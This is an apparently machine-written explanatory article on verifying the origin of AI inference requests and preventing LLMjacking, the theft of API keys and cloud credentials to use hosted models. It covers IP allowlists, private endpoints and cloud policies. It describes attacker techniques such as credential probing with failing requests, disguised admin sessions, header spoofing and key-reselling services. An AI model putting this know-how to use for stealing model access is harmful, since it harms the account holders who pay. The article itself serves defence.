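# Verifying Where AI Inference Requests Come From

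## What an inference request is and what its origin can mean

An inference request is a message asking a deployed AI model to produce an output. It travels over a network to a model endpoint, the address where a service accepts requests. Most services that sell access to models decide whether to answer by checking an API key, a long secret string sent with every request. Anyone who sees the key can copy and use it, so some services also check where a request comes from and refuse requests from the wrong place even if the key is valid.

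Approved environments are the networks, clusters, build systems or machines from which the account owner or the model operator has decided to accept requests. "Comes from" has several meanings, so a request can come from an approved environment in one sense but not in another.

Suppose a company sells a customer-support product built on a hosted model. Its production cluster, the group of servers that runs the product, sends all its requests through one public address, 203.0.113.10. Its build system rents a fresh virtual machine from an outside firm each time it tests a change to the code, so its addresses keep changing. One developer works on a laptop at home. A contractor at another firm tunes the product's prompts from that firm's computers. The company wants only these four to be able to reach the model.

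### The path of one request

A request from the production cluster starts in application code, which assembles an HTTP message. The body contains the prompt and the name of a model, and a header contains the key. Anthropic's *Authentication*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, gives the format of this header as "Authorization: Bearer" followed by the key. The client library usually adds another header with its own name and version. The caller writes all of this. The service can look up the key in its records, but it has no independent evidence for the rest.

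The server that runs the code has a private address, which can't be used on the public internet. A device at the edge of the cluster performs network address translation (NAT), replacing the private address with 203.0.113.10 and recording the change so that it can send replies back to the server. The provider sees only the new address. This is the source address, the IP address a request appears to the service to come from, and it is the same for every container in the cluster. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* tells customers who want to restrict requests by address to look up the address as it appears after any NAT, VPN, firewall or proxy, because the API evaluates the address that reaches OpenAI.

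Before the HTTP message crosses the internet, the client and server set up TLS, the encryption behind "https". The server presents a certificate, which the client verifies, but the client usually doesn't present one in return. The digital identity *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, states that such a channel does not require the server to authenticate the client unless this is specified. The service can observe the TLS version, the cipher and the host name the client requested, but none of these proves who the client is.

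A company may also decrypt its own traffic on purpose. Anthropic supports a control in which a customer's network proxy decrypts outgoing traffic and inserts a header listing the organisations whose accounts may be used from that network. Anthropic then receives a connection that the proxy opened, with a header that the application did not write.

On the provider's side, the connection ends at a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming requests over many servers. Those servers receive the balancer's address instead of the caller's. Load balancers from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, therefore pass the caller's address along in a header named X-Forwarded-For. A caller can also set this header, so the operator must read the value that its own balancer supplied. OpenAI's API also appears to sit behind an intermediary. In *401 ip_not_authorized on Render*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum,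 Nik_24 reported response headers from Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for other firms' sites.

Next, the service decides whether to answer, in two steps called authentication and authorization. NIST defines authentication as the process by which a claimant proves possession and control of something bound to an account, to show that they are the account's rightful user. Authorization is a "decision to grant access, typically automated by evaluating a subject's attributes". For the company's request, the service matches the key to an account, then decides whether that account may use this model and, where an origin rule exists, whether it may do so from this address.

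The first step is the weak point because an API key is a bearer credential, a secret that works for anyone who holds it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for sending such secrets over HTTP, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Authentication with a bearer credential therefore shows that the sender has the string, but does not show that the sender is the person or program that received it from the provider. A thief passes this step as easily as the company does, so stopping the thief requires a further condition, such as an origin rule.

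The standard HTTP error codes don't clearly cover a failed origin check. Jones and Hardt recommend status 401 for a token that has expired or is otherwise invalid, and 403 for a valid token with too few privileges. A valid key used from the wrong network fits neither case. OpenAI returns 401 with the code "ip_not_authorized", while Anthropic returns 403 when its proxy-header control blocks an account. An engineer who reads only the status number may waste time replacing a key that works.

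If the request passes, the model server receives the prompt and computes an answer. A prompt that opens with "this message comes from the production cluster" is only text, so it proves nothing about its sender.

The service can also keep a record of what it observed. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, a guide to logging for Amazon's hosted models, includes a sample record of one request from May 2026. The record contains a user name, an account number, an access key identifier, the source address 192.0.2.0, the model name, the TLS version and a flag showing that the caller used a bearer token. It also contains a client string, which describes the library that the caller used or claims to have used. In this case the string is "OpenAI/Python 1.50.0", although the model is one of Anthropic's. The account owner gets these records only after switching them on, at extra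 cost. If the request came through a private endpoint, a route through the cloud provider's own network, AWS also logs the endpoint's identifier. For calls from Amazon's own services, the "source address" field holds a DNS name instead of an address.

### Five meanings of "origin"

Web developers know the word from the Origin header, which browsers attach to some of the requests that web pages make. Programs running on servers normally leave it out, and it has nothing to do with the subject here. In the checks that matter for inference requests, "origin" can mean the source address, the credential, the workload, the tested state of the machine, or the person or organisation behind the request. A workload is a running piece of software, such as a container or a build job, that sends requests without a person logging in. For the company's four callers the five look like this:

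| | Production cluster | Build system | Developer's laptop | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | 203.0.113.10 | Changes from job to job | The home connection's address | An address of the contractor's firm |
| Credential | Key of a non-human account | Key of a non-human account | The developer's personal key | A key that the company issued |
| Workload | The support product | A test job | None: a person runs the tools | None: a person runs the tools |
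| Machine | The company can test it | An outside firm runs it | The company can test it | Outside the company's control |
| Person or organisation | The company | The company | A named employee | Another firm |

Moving an API key to another machine can change the address its requests come from without changing the credential. Nik_24 reported that one API key worked on a local machine but failed with OpenAI's address error from Render, a company that hosts applications. The poster found no address restriction in the account's settings, so the error message is the only evidence of an address rule, but this failure would be expected if a rule allowed the first environment and not the second. It is at least as common for many senders to share one address. A customer can admit calls from OpenAI's products by allowing OpenAI's published addresses, but according to OpenAI's *IP egress ranges*, such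 a list identifies a network and "not a specific user or workspace". Anthropic likewise does not offer separate outgoing addresses for each organisation, so a customer who admits its range admits Anthropic's infrastructure as a whole.

A credential need not correspond to one person or program. Anthropic issues personal keys, which act as a user, and service account keys, which act as a non-human account with its own permissions and audit record. An older type, the workspace key, acts as neither and keeps working after the employee who created it has left. Even a personal key identifies its owner only while the owner keeps it private. If the developer lends the laptop's key to the contractor, the provider will attribute the contractor's requests to the developer. Such sharing is common for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. *AI Identity*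 (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run their agents on shared API keys.

Workload checks identify the running software. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* distinguishes an API key, which is itself a credential, from a service account, which is issued credentials on demand after the platform running the software has confirmed the software's identity. A customer typically registers its production cluster, staging cluster and build system as separate identity sources, so the service can tell them apart even when their addresses are useless for this. But an intruder who gets inside the software inherits its identity. In an attack reconstructed on the AWS security blog, the intruder used a role named "webdev". The first suspicious event was a failed attempt to create a new user, followed about an hour and a half later by a call to one of Amazon's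 models. The log shows the webdev role for both events, and the role was genuine, though the intruder was not its intended user.

Attestation provides evidence of what machine or software is running. For iPhone and Mac apps that call Claude directly, Anthropic accepts proof from Apple's App Attest service that an installation is a genuine, unmodified build of an app the customer registered, and issues a token that lasts an hour. Anthropic's *App Attest for iOS and macOS apps* says the proof "identifies your app, not the person using it", so a stolen phone with an unmodified copy of the app would pass.

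The contractor's requests have the opposite mismatch. The company has approved the firm and signed a contract with it, so their origin is acceptable in the legal sense. But they come from a network the company does not run and a machine it has never tested, so a rule based on addresses or machines will block them until someone makes an exception.

### Who sets the rule and who bears the loss

The same check can serve three different arrangements. In the most familiar, a customer restricts its own account at a hosted provider by setting a rule that the provider enforces. At OpenAI, the organisation's owner can enter the permitted addresses in the account settings. Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* (2026) describes a procedure in which Enterprise customers send their address ranges to Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic then validates the source address of every authenticated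 request. If a thief gets through and uses the account, which is known as LLMjacking, the customer pays for the usage. Because the customer bears most of the loss, providers can reasonably leave the rule optional.

An organisation that serves its own model sets the rule, enforces it and bears the loss, which can include computing capacity and any data or internal tools connected to the model. The danger is often that it has set no rule. Ashley D'Andrea of Keeper Security lists the usual routes to exposure in The Hacker News: a team exposes an internal endpoint to speed up testing and postpones authentication, a demonstration server is never taken down, or everyone assumes an "internal" endpoint is safe although people can reach it through a VPN. Keeper sells access controls and the article gives no counts, so it is better evidence of how exposure happens than of how often.

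In the third arrangement, a developer limits an unreleased or dangerous model to approved partners. The developer sets the rule, and much of the loss can fall on people who are not party to any agreement, such as the victims of an attack that the model helped to plan. A customer protecting its own bill has every reason to keep its key private, but a partner's employee may see the rule as an obstacle and pass the key to an unapproved colleague, with little harm to the partner. A bearer credential does nothing to stop its holder from sharing it. So the developer has reason to require stronger evidence of origin than a customer would choose for itself, and to make it a condition of access.

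In all three, an origin check does not show whether a prompt is harmful. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content", and the same point holds for the other four meanings. Suppose a user of the company's support product asks for help writing malware. The request passes every origin check because the production cluster forwards it from 203.0.113.10, under the right key, from the right software on an untampered machine, on behalf of a paying customer in good standing. A thief who uses the company's key from elsewhere to translate a recipe rightly fails the address check, though the prompt is harmless. Whether to answer the malware request is a matter for the model's training and any filters the operator runs on prompts and outputs.

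## What happens when a valid key is accepted from anywhere

A service that accepts a valid key from any network will also accept it from a thief. In May 2024, Sysdig, a cloud security company, named this kind of theft LLMjacking. Most of the evidence comes from security companies that either investigated break-ins at their customers or set traps to observe attackers.

### The first cases, in 2024

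*LLMjacking*, which Brucato (2024) wrote for Sysdig, describes an attack that began on a server with a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. The intruders copied cloud credentials from the server and used them to reach Claude models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models.

They first had to learn, without attracting attention, what the credentials could do. Providers measure and bill text in small chunks called tokens, and a request can set the maximum number of tokens in the answer. The intruders set it to minus one, so the request was bound to fail, but the error message showed whether the credentials could use the model. "Access denied" would have meant that they could not, while an error about the invalid number meant that they could. The intruders' script could run similar tests against ten AI services. They also checked whether the account owner was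 recording prompts. Amazon's log captured the source address of the probe, and Brucato published four addresses linked to the attack.

Brucato's best-known figure, more than $46,000 a day, is a calculated worst case, not an actual bill. Amazon's quota for Claude 2 allowed 500,000 tokens a minute in each region. At an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, using the full quota costs $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. Brucato multiplied this by four regions to get $46,080. A thief would have to use the full quota in all four regions all day to reach that total.

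Permiso, another security company, wanted to know what thieves did with the models. Its affected clients had not recorded any prompts, so it built a honeypot, a decoy account meant to be attacked, and turned on full recording. On 25 June 2024, according to Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked*, the team put a working key in a file on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Intruders tried it within minutes. Amazon's automated scans found the exposed key the same day, and Amazon emailed Permiso a warning with suggested corrective action. For the next six weeks, visitors from twelve networks kept testing what the key could reach. On 1 August Amazon applied a quarantine policy to the key, but the policy didn't cover Bedrock at the time. Heavy use began on 5 August, and the team counted more than 75,000 successful requests over two days. Amazon cut off access about 35 hours after the volume reached the thousands.

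Almost all the requests came from a single address in Moldova. The prompts showed that someone was using the stolen access to run a sexual role-play chat service, and a small share of the prompts involved the sexual exploitation of children. Besides the bill, the account owner has to worry that the provider's records attribute those prompts to the owner's key.

Permiso's single honeypot can't establish how long thieves usually wait before using a key heavily. The operator it caught may also have been unusually careless. Many thieves manage their keys with oai-reverse-proxy, a free program that forwards requests from many users through a pool of keys. By default, it rejects Amazon keys from accounts that record prompts, so an operator who kept that setting would have avoided the honeypot.

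### Bigger bills and a resale market in 2026

By 2026 investigators were finding real charges larger than Brucato's hypothetical one. Google's threat intelligence group and its incident response business, Mandiant, reported them that November in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine quotes the report's central finding that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in individual incidents, and reached $1 million in total at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, across North America, South America and Asia Pacific.

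Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group told journalists in Warsaw that his team saw only a few such incidents early in the year but now sees an ecosystem. He said that buyers pay little for a private person's account and more for a company's. Infor.pl's report on the briefing, *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026), adds that average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026.

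The trade in stolen AI access has specialised, with one group breaking in and another running what Google calls an "LLM Mixer", a gateway that pools stolen access and sells it to subscribers. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes one such service, Jet Night, which sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. A supplier feeding Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to models in less than eight hours, and the victim was left with nearly $1 million in charges. If all the charges came from those eight hours, each call cost up to about $2 on average. But Infor.pl attributes the total to the Jet Night service without tying it to the eight hours, so the cost per call is uncertain.

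Google concludes from the price gap that Jet Night can only make a profit with stolen keys. The repeated outages announced on the service's Telegram channel are consistent with this, since service would be interrupted when a victim revoked a key. The price alone is weaker evidence, because a reseller can also save money by quietly sending customers' prompts to inferior models. Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, raises this risk in its account of the trade. Unit 42 calls the resellers "transfer stations" and found many advertising on Chinese marketplaces such as Taobao. Some of their customers are ordinary developers looking for cheap access, or people in regions where the provider does not sell.

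A May 2026 case in CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) shows how little time a victim may have. The attacker started with a long-term access key for a cloud account. CrowdStrike does not name the cloud provider, but Permiso had recorded several of the listed commands on Bedrock. The attacker checked which account the key belonged to, tested its permissions with trial commands that changed nothing, and then tried to call a model. The call failed, partly because the victim had not filled in a required form describing the intended use.

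So the attacker used the key to obtain temporary credentials with administrator rights. The attacker named the new session "console-session" to make it look like an employee's ordinary login, and used it to submit the form. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes, roughly 1,600 a second, before the provider's rate limits took effect. Most of them varied widely in length and went to many different models, as traffic from many paying customers would. Others were tiny requests to one large model in one region, probably sent to check that the service was still up.

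The figure of 200,000 counts all requests sent, including some that returned errors. CrowdStrike does not say how many succeeded, and, as Shivam points out in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, it does not give the final bill either. The count is therefore good evidence of how fast the requests were sent, but not of how much they cost.

None of these sources can show how common LLMjacking is. Google, CrowdStrike, Permiso, Sysdig and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products or services, so they have a commercial reason to publicise alarming cases. Their samples are also skewed, because companies call in Mandiant or Unit 42 after noticing a loss, and presumably more often after a large one. When an address rule blocks a theft, there is no bill and no investigation, so the published cases lean towards victims who had no such rule. Some reports may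 also cover the same incident. Unit 42 also describes charges of nearly $1 million, and neither it nor Google names the victims, so the two may have worked on the same case.

### Endpoints with no authentication

All the thefts described so far involved a valid credential. Some endpoints, such as the forgotten test and demonstration servers mentioned earlier, never check for one, so an intruder doesn't need a key. Google's investigators found thieves looking for both valid keys and exposed endpoints, but stolen keys and exposed endpoints need different fixes.

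The largest count of attacks on open endpoints comes from Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that the company's honeypots, which imitated exposed AI servers, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Automated scanners looked for programs such as Ollama and vLLM, which people use to run models on their own hardware. Ollama usually runs on port 11434, so an unprotected copy is easy to find through Shodan or Censys, search engines that index internet-connected machines.

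On average, two to eight hours after the public scans, a second set of machines tested what the scanners had found. They tried placeholder keys, listed the available models and checked the quality of the answers. Cohen and Fogel linked these machines to silver.inc, a marketplace that offered access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

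All 35,000 sessions were attempts against decoys, so nobody lost money in them. The total may also include a different kind of attack. By late January, 60 percent of the traffic came from what Cohen and Fogel believe was a separate group looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to files, databases and other tools. That group seemed to want access to the organisation's internal systems more than free answers from a model. The count shows that an open endpoint is likely to be found quickly, but not how many real endpoints thieves are using.

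Cohen and Fogel rightly put authentication first among their remedies, because replacing a stolen key does not protect a server that doesn't require one. A firewall that admits only approved networks would also have kept the scanners out. Cohen and Fogel also recommend blocking the 256 addresses they associate with silver.inc, but this is weaker because the operator can move to other addresses. An allowlist refuses every address not on it, so it works even if no one knows where the attacker is.

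Some endpoints have to stay open to the public. For example, the operator of a company's support chatbot can't require customers to connect from an approved network, so it has to rely on limits on how much each visitor can use the chatbot.

### Which thefts an origin check would have stopped

An origin check works best against a thief who copies a key and uses it somewhere else. Permiso's honeypot had no approved network, but suppose the support company from the first section had leaked its production key in the same way. If the provider had accepted that key only from 203.0.113.10, it would have refused both the traffic from Moldova and the six weeks of probing before it. Thieves design their probes to avoid notice. One group in Google's investigation harvested keys from public GitHub files and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. An address rule does not depend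 on volume, so it would stop even the first small request.

Resale makes this the typical case. A reseller collects keys from many victims and sends its customers' requests through its own servers, which are normally outside every victim's network. Unit 42 lists twelve source addresses for malicious calls and recommends network boundaries so that stolen keys won't work from a reseller's servers. It doesn't report testing this advice. The press accounts of Google's report don't give source addresses for the Jet Night traffic, so the claim that a network rule would have stopped it is an inference from how resellers work.

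The same reasoning covers session tokens, which a service issues after a user logs in. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 ran a fake sign-up portal where visitors pasted in data containing a live token. Whoever holds the token skips the password and the second login step, because the real user has already completed both. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers who advertise such tokens openly. A network address check would catch a buyer who used one from home, if the service ran it on every request, not only at login.

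CrowdStrike's case is harder, because whether an address rule would have stopped the attacker depends on what the rule covered and who could change it. CrowdStrike does not state whether the attacker was working from outside the victim's network. If so, a rule on model requests alone would have refused the first attempt to call a model. But the attacker soon held administrator rights and could have deleted a rule kept in the same account. To remain effective, the rule would have had to cover every use of the original key, including the request for new credentials, and be kept where the attacker could not use the key to change it. Brucato recommends Amazon's service control policies, which an organisation sets centrally for its accounts, to limit what an over-privileged account can do. These policies could also protect an address rule.

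An intruder who controls the account can also create new identities. Unit 42 found that thieves with a developer's privileged login can issue new keys, remove spending limits and turn off alerts and logs. In one of Google's cases, the intruders left a backdoor account disguised as an internal tool for optimising bills. A rule attached to the old key does not cover a new one, but a rule for the whole account does unless the intruder removes it.

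In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were off when the attackers broke in, and Help Net Security reports that the attackers used stolen keys to turn them on. A company that doesn't use hosted models has little reason to write a rule about who may call them. Only a default rule that already covered every service in the account, or an alert when the AI services were turned on, would have helped. Mandiant's advice to defenders begins with that alert.

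Finally, an origin check does not stop thefts in which the request comes from an approved environment. The intruders on Brucato's Laravel server could have sent their requests from that server instead of taking the credentials elsewhere, and the requests would have passed if the server had been on the allowlist. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* mentions creating proxy services as one use of stolen access, and a proxy running on the victim's machines would have the victim's address. People who persuade a support chatbot to write code for them also pass, because the chatbot's requests come from an approved environment. Google's investigators also found thieves renting graphics processors on the victim's account. A thief who runs a private model on that hardware never contacts the provider's model endpoint, so an origin check there cannot stop them.

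## Restricting requests by network location

A provider can refuse requests made with a stolen key by checking where on the network each request comes from. The simplest rule is an allowlist, under which the service accepts requests only from listed source addresses or address ranges. Customers of the large cloud companies can also send requests through a private endpoint and have the cloud company refuse requests that arrive over the public internet.

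### How a service applies an allowlist

The service checks the translated address against the list, so the support company must list 203.0.113.10, not its servers' private addresses. AWS accepts only public addresses and ranges in the source-address rules of its access policies. Anthropic gives 10.0.0.0/8 as a sample entry for its own allowlist, but this can only illustrate the format, because requests from the public internet never arrive from that private range.

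An entry can cover one address or a range. An IPv4 address is 32 bits long, and the number after the slash is how many of the leading bits must match. The entry 203.0.113.0/24 fixes the first 24 bits and leaves 8 free, so it covers 2⁸, or 256, addresses. It matches 203.0.113.200 but not 203.0.114.10. A /16 covers 65,536 addresses. If the company rents only one address in that /24 and an engineer enters the whole range for convenience, the other 255 addresses may belong to strangers.

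A thief can't easily get past the comparison by writing a false source address on the packets. Inference requests normally travel over TCP, which sets up a connection before any data moves. The client sends an opening packet, and the server replies to the source address on that packet with a 32-bit number that should be unpredictable. The client must acknowledge this number to complete the connection. If a thief elsewhere writes 203.0.113.10 on the opening packet, the reply goes to the company's NAT device, and the thief has to guess the number from about 4.3 billion possibilities. Even after a correct guess, the thief would need to read the server's next messages to set up TLS encryption, and those also go to the NAT device. False addresses do work for flooding a server with junk, because that needs no reply.

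This protection fails against someone who can intercept the replies. Networks announce which addresses they can reach, and an attacker who controls a network can announce a false route to someone else's addresses. In April 2018, attackers did this to part of Amazon's DNS service and used the diverted traffic to steal cryptocurrency. Diverting traffic this way takes far more effort than copying a key, so it is an unlikely way to steal cheap model access, though a well-funded attacker might consider it worthwhile for a restricted model.

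A model server behind a load balancer has to read the caller's address from the X-Forwarded-For header, where an entry is reliable only if a proxy the operator trusts wrote it. Suppose a thief at 192.0.2.55 sends a request with the header already set to 203.0.113.10, an allowed address. A typical load balancer adds the address it sees to the end, so the model server receives "203.0.113.10, 192.0.2.55". A server that reads the first entry will admit the thief, so it should read the last, which its own balancer wrote. With two trusted proxies in a row, the right entry is the second from the end. The operator also has to block direct connections to the model server, since a caller who bypasses the balancer can write the whole header.

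A proxy can avoid the counting by overwriting the header. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with tenant restrictions* requires a company's proxy to do this on every request for the header described earlier, which lists the organisations whose accounts people may use from the company's network. If the proxy added the header only when it was absent, an employee could set it in advance, naming the organisation behind a personal account, and the proxy would leave it alone.

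### Allowlists at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI offers an allowlist to all its API customers. An organisation's owner enters up to 50 addresses or ranges, can test whether an address falls within them, and switches the list on for one project or the whole organisation. OpenAI advises starting with a single project. Changes can take up to 15 minutes to apply. Once the list is in effect, a request from any other address fails with the 401 error described earlier and the message "Your IP is not authorized to access this organization."

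The delay matters most when the owner is removing an address. If an intruder takes over a server at an approved address, the server may be able to send requests for another 15 minutes after the owner removes that address. The attacker in CrowdStrike's case sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, so the owner should also revoke the key.

A thief who gets the address error also learns that the key probably belongs to a real account and may work from a different address. Each allowlist belongs to an organisation or project, so OpenAI presumably has to look up the key to find the right list. Brucato described similar probes, in which a deliberately failed request showed whether a credential was worth keeping. The owner therefore has reason to replace a leaked key even if the allowlist has refused every attempt to use it.

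If a project has its own active list, OpenAI applies that list in place of the organisation's list rather than combining the two. Suppose the support company's organisation list contains only 203.0.113.10, and the company creates a project for the contractor whose list contains the contractor's office range, 198.51.100.0/24. A key from the contractor's project now works from 256 addresses, none of which the company controls, and fails from the company's own production cluster. The organisation's list still protects the production keys, but someone who checked only the organisation's settings would think that just one address could reach the account.

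Under OpenAI's rule, a project's list replaces the organisation's, so the owner has to inspect every project's list to know which addresses can use the account. Switching off a loose project list makes the project safer, because the organisation's list applies again. If OpenAI instead required both lists to permit an address, no project could allow an address outside the organisation's list. The company would then have to put the contractor's range on the organisation's list and give production a stricter list of its own.

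The allowlist does not cover OpenAI's website or user sign-in. A thief with an owner's password or live session could therefore change the list from an unapproved address. The list protects against a stolen API key, but the accounts that can edit it need separate protection.

Anthropic has two allowlists for different products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), API customers have been able to set one up since 5 November in the Claude Console, the website where they manage their accounts. The feature is in beta and accepts up to 1,000 addresses or ranges per organisation, twenty times OpenAI's limit. Anthropic says it is meant to limit where a leaked API key can work. But it blocks requests only to "covered services", which are listed in a separate guide, so customers need to check that guide before assuming that the rule protects every interface.

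The older allowlist is for Enterprise plans, through which a company's staff use Claude. Anthropic asks customers to include the IP addresses of their offices and VPN exit points, since people whose addresses are missing could lose access. Anthropic treats Enterprise and Console organisations as separate, so a company with both shouldn't assume that an allowlist for its employees also restricts its API keys.

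Neither list would necessarily cover the same models when another provider sells them. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, is available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as the Claude API. A thief with the company's Amazon credentials would call Claude through Bedrock, where Amazon's access rules apply. This is a practical risk, because Mandiant found thieves enabling AI services that their victims had never used.

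### Private endpoints and cloud network policies

A private endpoint gives the model service an address inside the customer's network. For Amazon Bedrock, the customer creates the endpoint in a VPC, a private network within its AWS account. AWS then places a network interface there, and traffic for Bedrock enters through it. AWS says servers in the VPC don't need public addresses to reach Bedrock this way. If the customer turns on private DNS, Bedrock's usual host name resolves to the private interface, so the application code doesn't have to change.

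Adding a private endpoint for Bedrock does not close the public route. Barking Iguana's *Pop Quiz*, an exam question on a personal site, describes a team that adds a private endpoint and a security lead who then records that access to Bedrock is restricted. That would be true only if a policy on the endpoint limited who could use it and for which models, because AWS allows full access to Bedrock through a new endpoint by default.

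Even a strict endpoint policy is not enough against a stolen credential. It controls what may pass through that endpoint, and a thief using the public internet never passes through it. To stop the thief, the company needs a policy on the credential or the account that refuses model calls from anywhere except its network. The following policy applies to inference a condition that AWS uses in an example for a storage bucket:

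```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "DenyModelCallsFromElsewhere",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": [
      "bedrock:InvokeModel",
      "bedrock:InvokeModelWithResponseStream",
      "bedrock-mantle:CreateInference"
    ],
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringNotEquals": { "aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-0a1b2c3d" }
    }
  }]
}
```

| Part of the policy | Effect |
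|---|---|
| Effect | AWS refuses any request that matches the rest of the statement, even if another policy permits it. |
| Action | The statement applies to three ways of running a model. The third belongs to a newer Bedrock interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. |
| Resource | The asterisk includes every model. |
| Condition | The statement matches unless the request came through a private endpoint in the named VPC. A request from the public internet carries no VPC identifier, so it matches too and AWS refuses it. |

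The policy grants nothing. The production software still needs a valid credential and a separate permission to call the model.

Small changes can reverse the effect of such a rule. AWS treats a condition whose comparison operator ends in "IfExists" as satisfied when the request lacks the relevant information. This is harmless in a rule that denies access, because a request with no VPC identifier still meets the condition for refusal. But if a rule allows access when the VPC identifier, if present, equals the company's, a request from the public internet also satisfies the condition because it has no identifier, and AWS may let it in.

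Moving from an allowlist to a private endpoint can also lock the company out. According to AWS, requests through a VPC endpoint do not include the source address that its address rules check. If an older policy denies every request whose source address is not 203.0.113.10, it also denies requests with no source address, so the production cluster would lose access as soon as private DNS sent its traffic through the new endpoint. The company has to replace the address condition with a network condition when it makes the switch.

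Each Bedrock interface also needs its own private endpoint. If the company created one only for the older interface, requests in OpenAI's format would still travel over the public internet, and the policy above would refuse them. AWS (2026) announced in February that customers in more than a dozen regions could create private endpoints for the newer interface. Instead of listing each of its networks, a company can use a condition introduced by AWS (2025) to admit only networks in chosen regions, which may help if it has to keep its data in Europe.

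The company should set the policy centrally, as a service control policy, so that an intruder with administrator rights in one account can't delete it. AWS confirms that such a policy restricts even the root user of a member account. Unlike a project's allowlist at OpenAI, a member account's own settings can't loosen the central policy. But the policy doesn't affect the organisation's management account, so the company shouldn't run models there.

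Microsoft puts the main network setting on the model resource. By default, Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, accepts a valid key from anywhere on the internet, as the tutorial site Adam the Automator warns. *Securely accessing an Azure OpenAI model from an Azure Logic Apps Standard* (2026) explains how to change this. The customer creates a private endpoint, checks that Azure has approved it, and then disables public network access on the resource. Azure then rejects calls from outside the private network, including those from developers' own computers and the testing page in Azure's web portal. This is simpler than Amazon's arrangement, but it protects only one resource. An intruder with enough rights could create a second resource with public access unless the company has a wider policy against it.

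Google's VPC Service Controls restrict access to Vertex AI, its platform for hosted models, at the level of whole projects. An administrator draws a perimeter around one or more projects and chooses which Google services it protects. If Vertex AI is among them, Google refuses calls from outside the perimeter even when the credentials are valid. The administrator can make exceptions for particular public address ranges or identities, so one policy can combine a private network with an allowlist. As with Amazon's policies, a private route alone doesn't block outside calls, because a customer can give its servers private access to Google's services without setting up a perimeter.

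OpenAI also offers a private route to its own API, called *Private Link*. The application looks up a special host name, which the customer's private DNS translates to an address inside the customer's Azure network. Azure carries the request from there to a gateway that OpenAI runs. The customer must first tell OpenAI which Azure subscriptions need access, and OpenAI must approve them. Software running on Amazon's or Google's cloud must connect to Azure first to use the service.

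Private Link does not work with OpenAI's IP allowlist. OpenAI does not explain why, but an allowlist checks a request's public source address, and a request that stays on a private network may not have one. Amazon's address rules have the same limitation.

A thief may still be able to use a company's stolen API key over the internet after the company adopts Private Link to keep its own traffic off it. OpenAI describes Private Link as changing only the network path, with the usual API key still required. The setup instructions don't include a step that stops the same key from working at OpenAI's public endpoint, and the allowlist that would normally stop it is incompatible with Private Link. The company should test a production key from an outside network before relying on Private Link to protect against theft.

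### Cases that test a location rule

An allowlist offers little protection when strangers can send requests from the same addresses. The support company's build system changes address from job to job, so to admit it the company would have to approve every address of the firm that runs the machines. A thief with the company's key could then open an account with that firm and run a job from an approved address. An address shared by many customers of an office building or commercial VPN has the same weakness, though a thief may find it harder to join one of those networks.

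The problem also affects companies that run their own models and let AI products connect to them, because many customers share the outgoing addresses that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. If a company accepts requests from these addresses without a credential, another user of the same product may be able to direct it to the company's model. OpenAI's address ranges also change, so it advises customers to download them regularly. Anthropic tells customers to control which of their systems Claude can call by setting the websites allowed for each credential. This limits what the company's own Claude users can reach, but the company's server still needs to authenticate requests from other customers' Claude users.

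A private network avoids this difficulty because the cloud provider checks the identifier of the customer's network. Other customers' requests come from different networks, even if their machines share the same hardware.

When a company deletes a virtual machine, its public address usually returns to the cloud provider's pool, and the provider may assign it to someone else. If the old address is still on the allowlist, the new user meets the location condition. One party can collect many of these addresses. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds*, Pauley and colleagues (2022) started more than three million short-lived servers in one of Amazon's regions over 101 days. They received about 1.5 million different addresses, roughly 56 percent of the pool they were studying.

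They studied traffic and settings that previous tenants had left pointing to those addresses. They did not test allowlists at AI providers, and a thief would still need the right key. But the experiment shows that an attacker doesn't need to wait to get one particular address by chance. A company can prevent this by reserving a fixed address for its exit point. When the company no longer needs the address, it should remove the address from the allowlist before giving it up. For an OpenAI allowlist, it should wait 15 minutes between the two steps.

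An intruder inside the approved network passes the location check without borrowing or reusing an address. A neglected analytics tool in the production cluster shares the support product's source address, so the provider can't tell their requests apart. Someone who breaks into the tool and finds the product's key can use it from there. A private endpoint doesn't help if both programs can reach it with that key. The company can reduce the risk by moving the support product to a separate network with its own exit, or by restricting which identities can use the private endpoint and which models they can reach through it.

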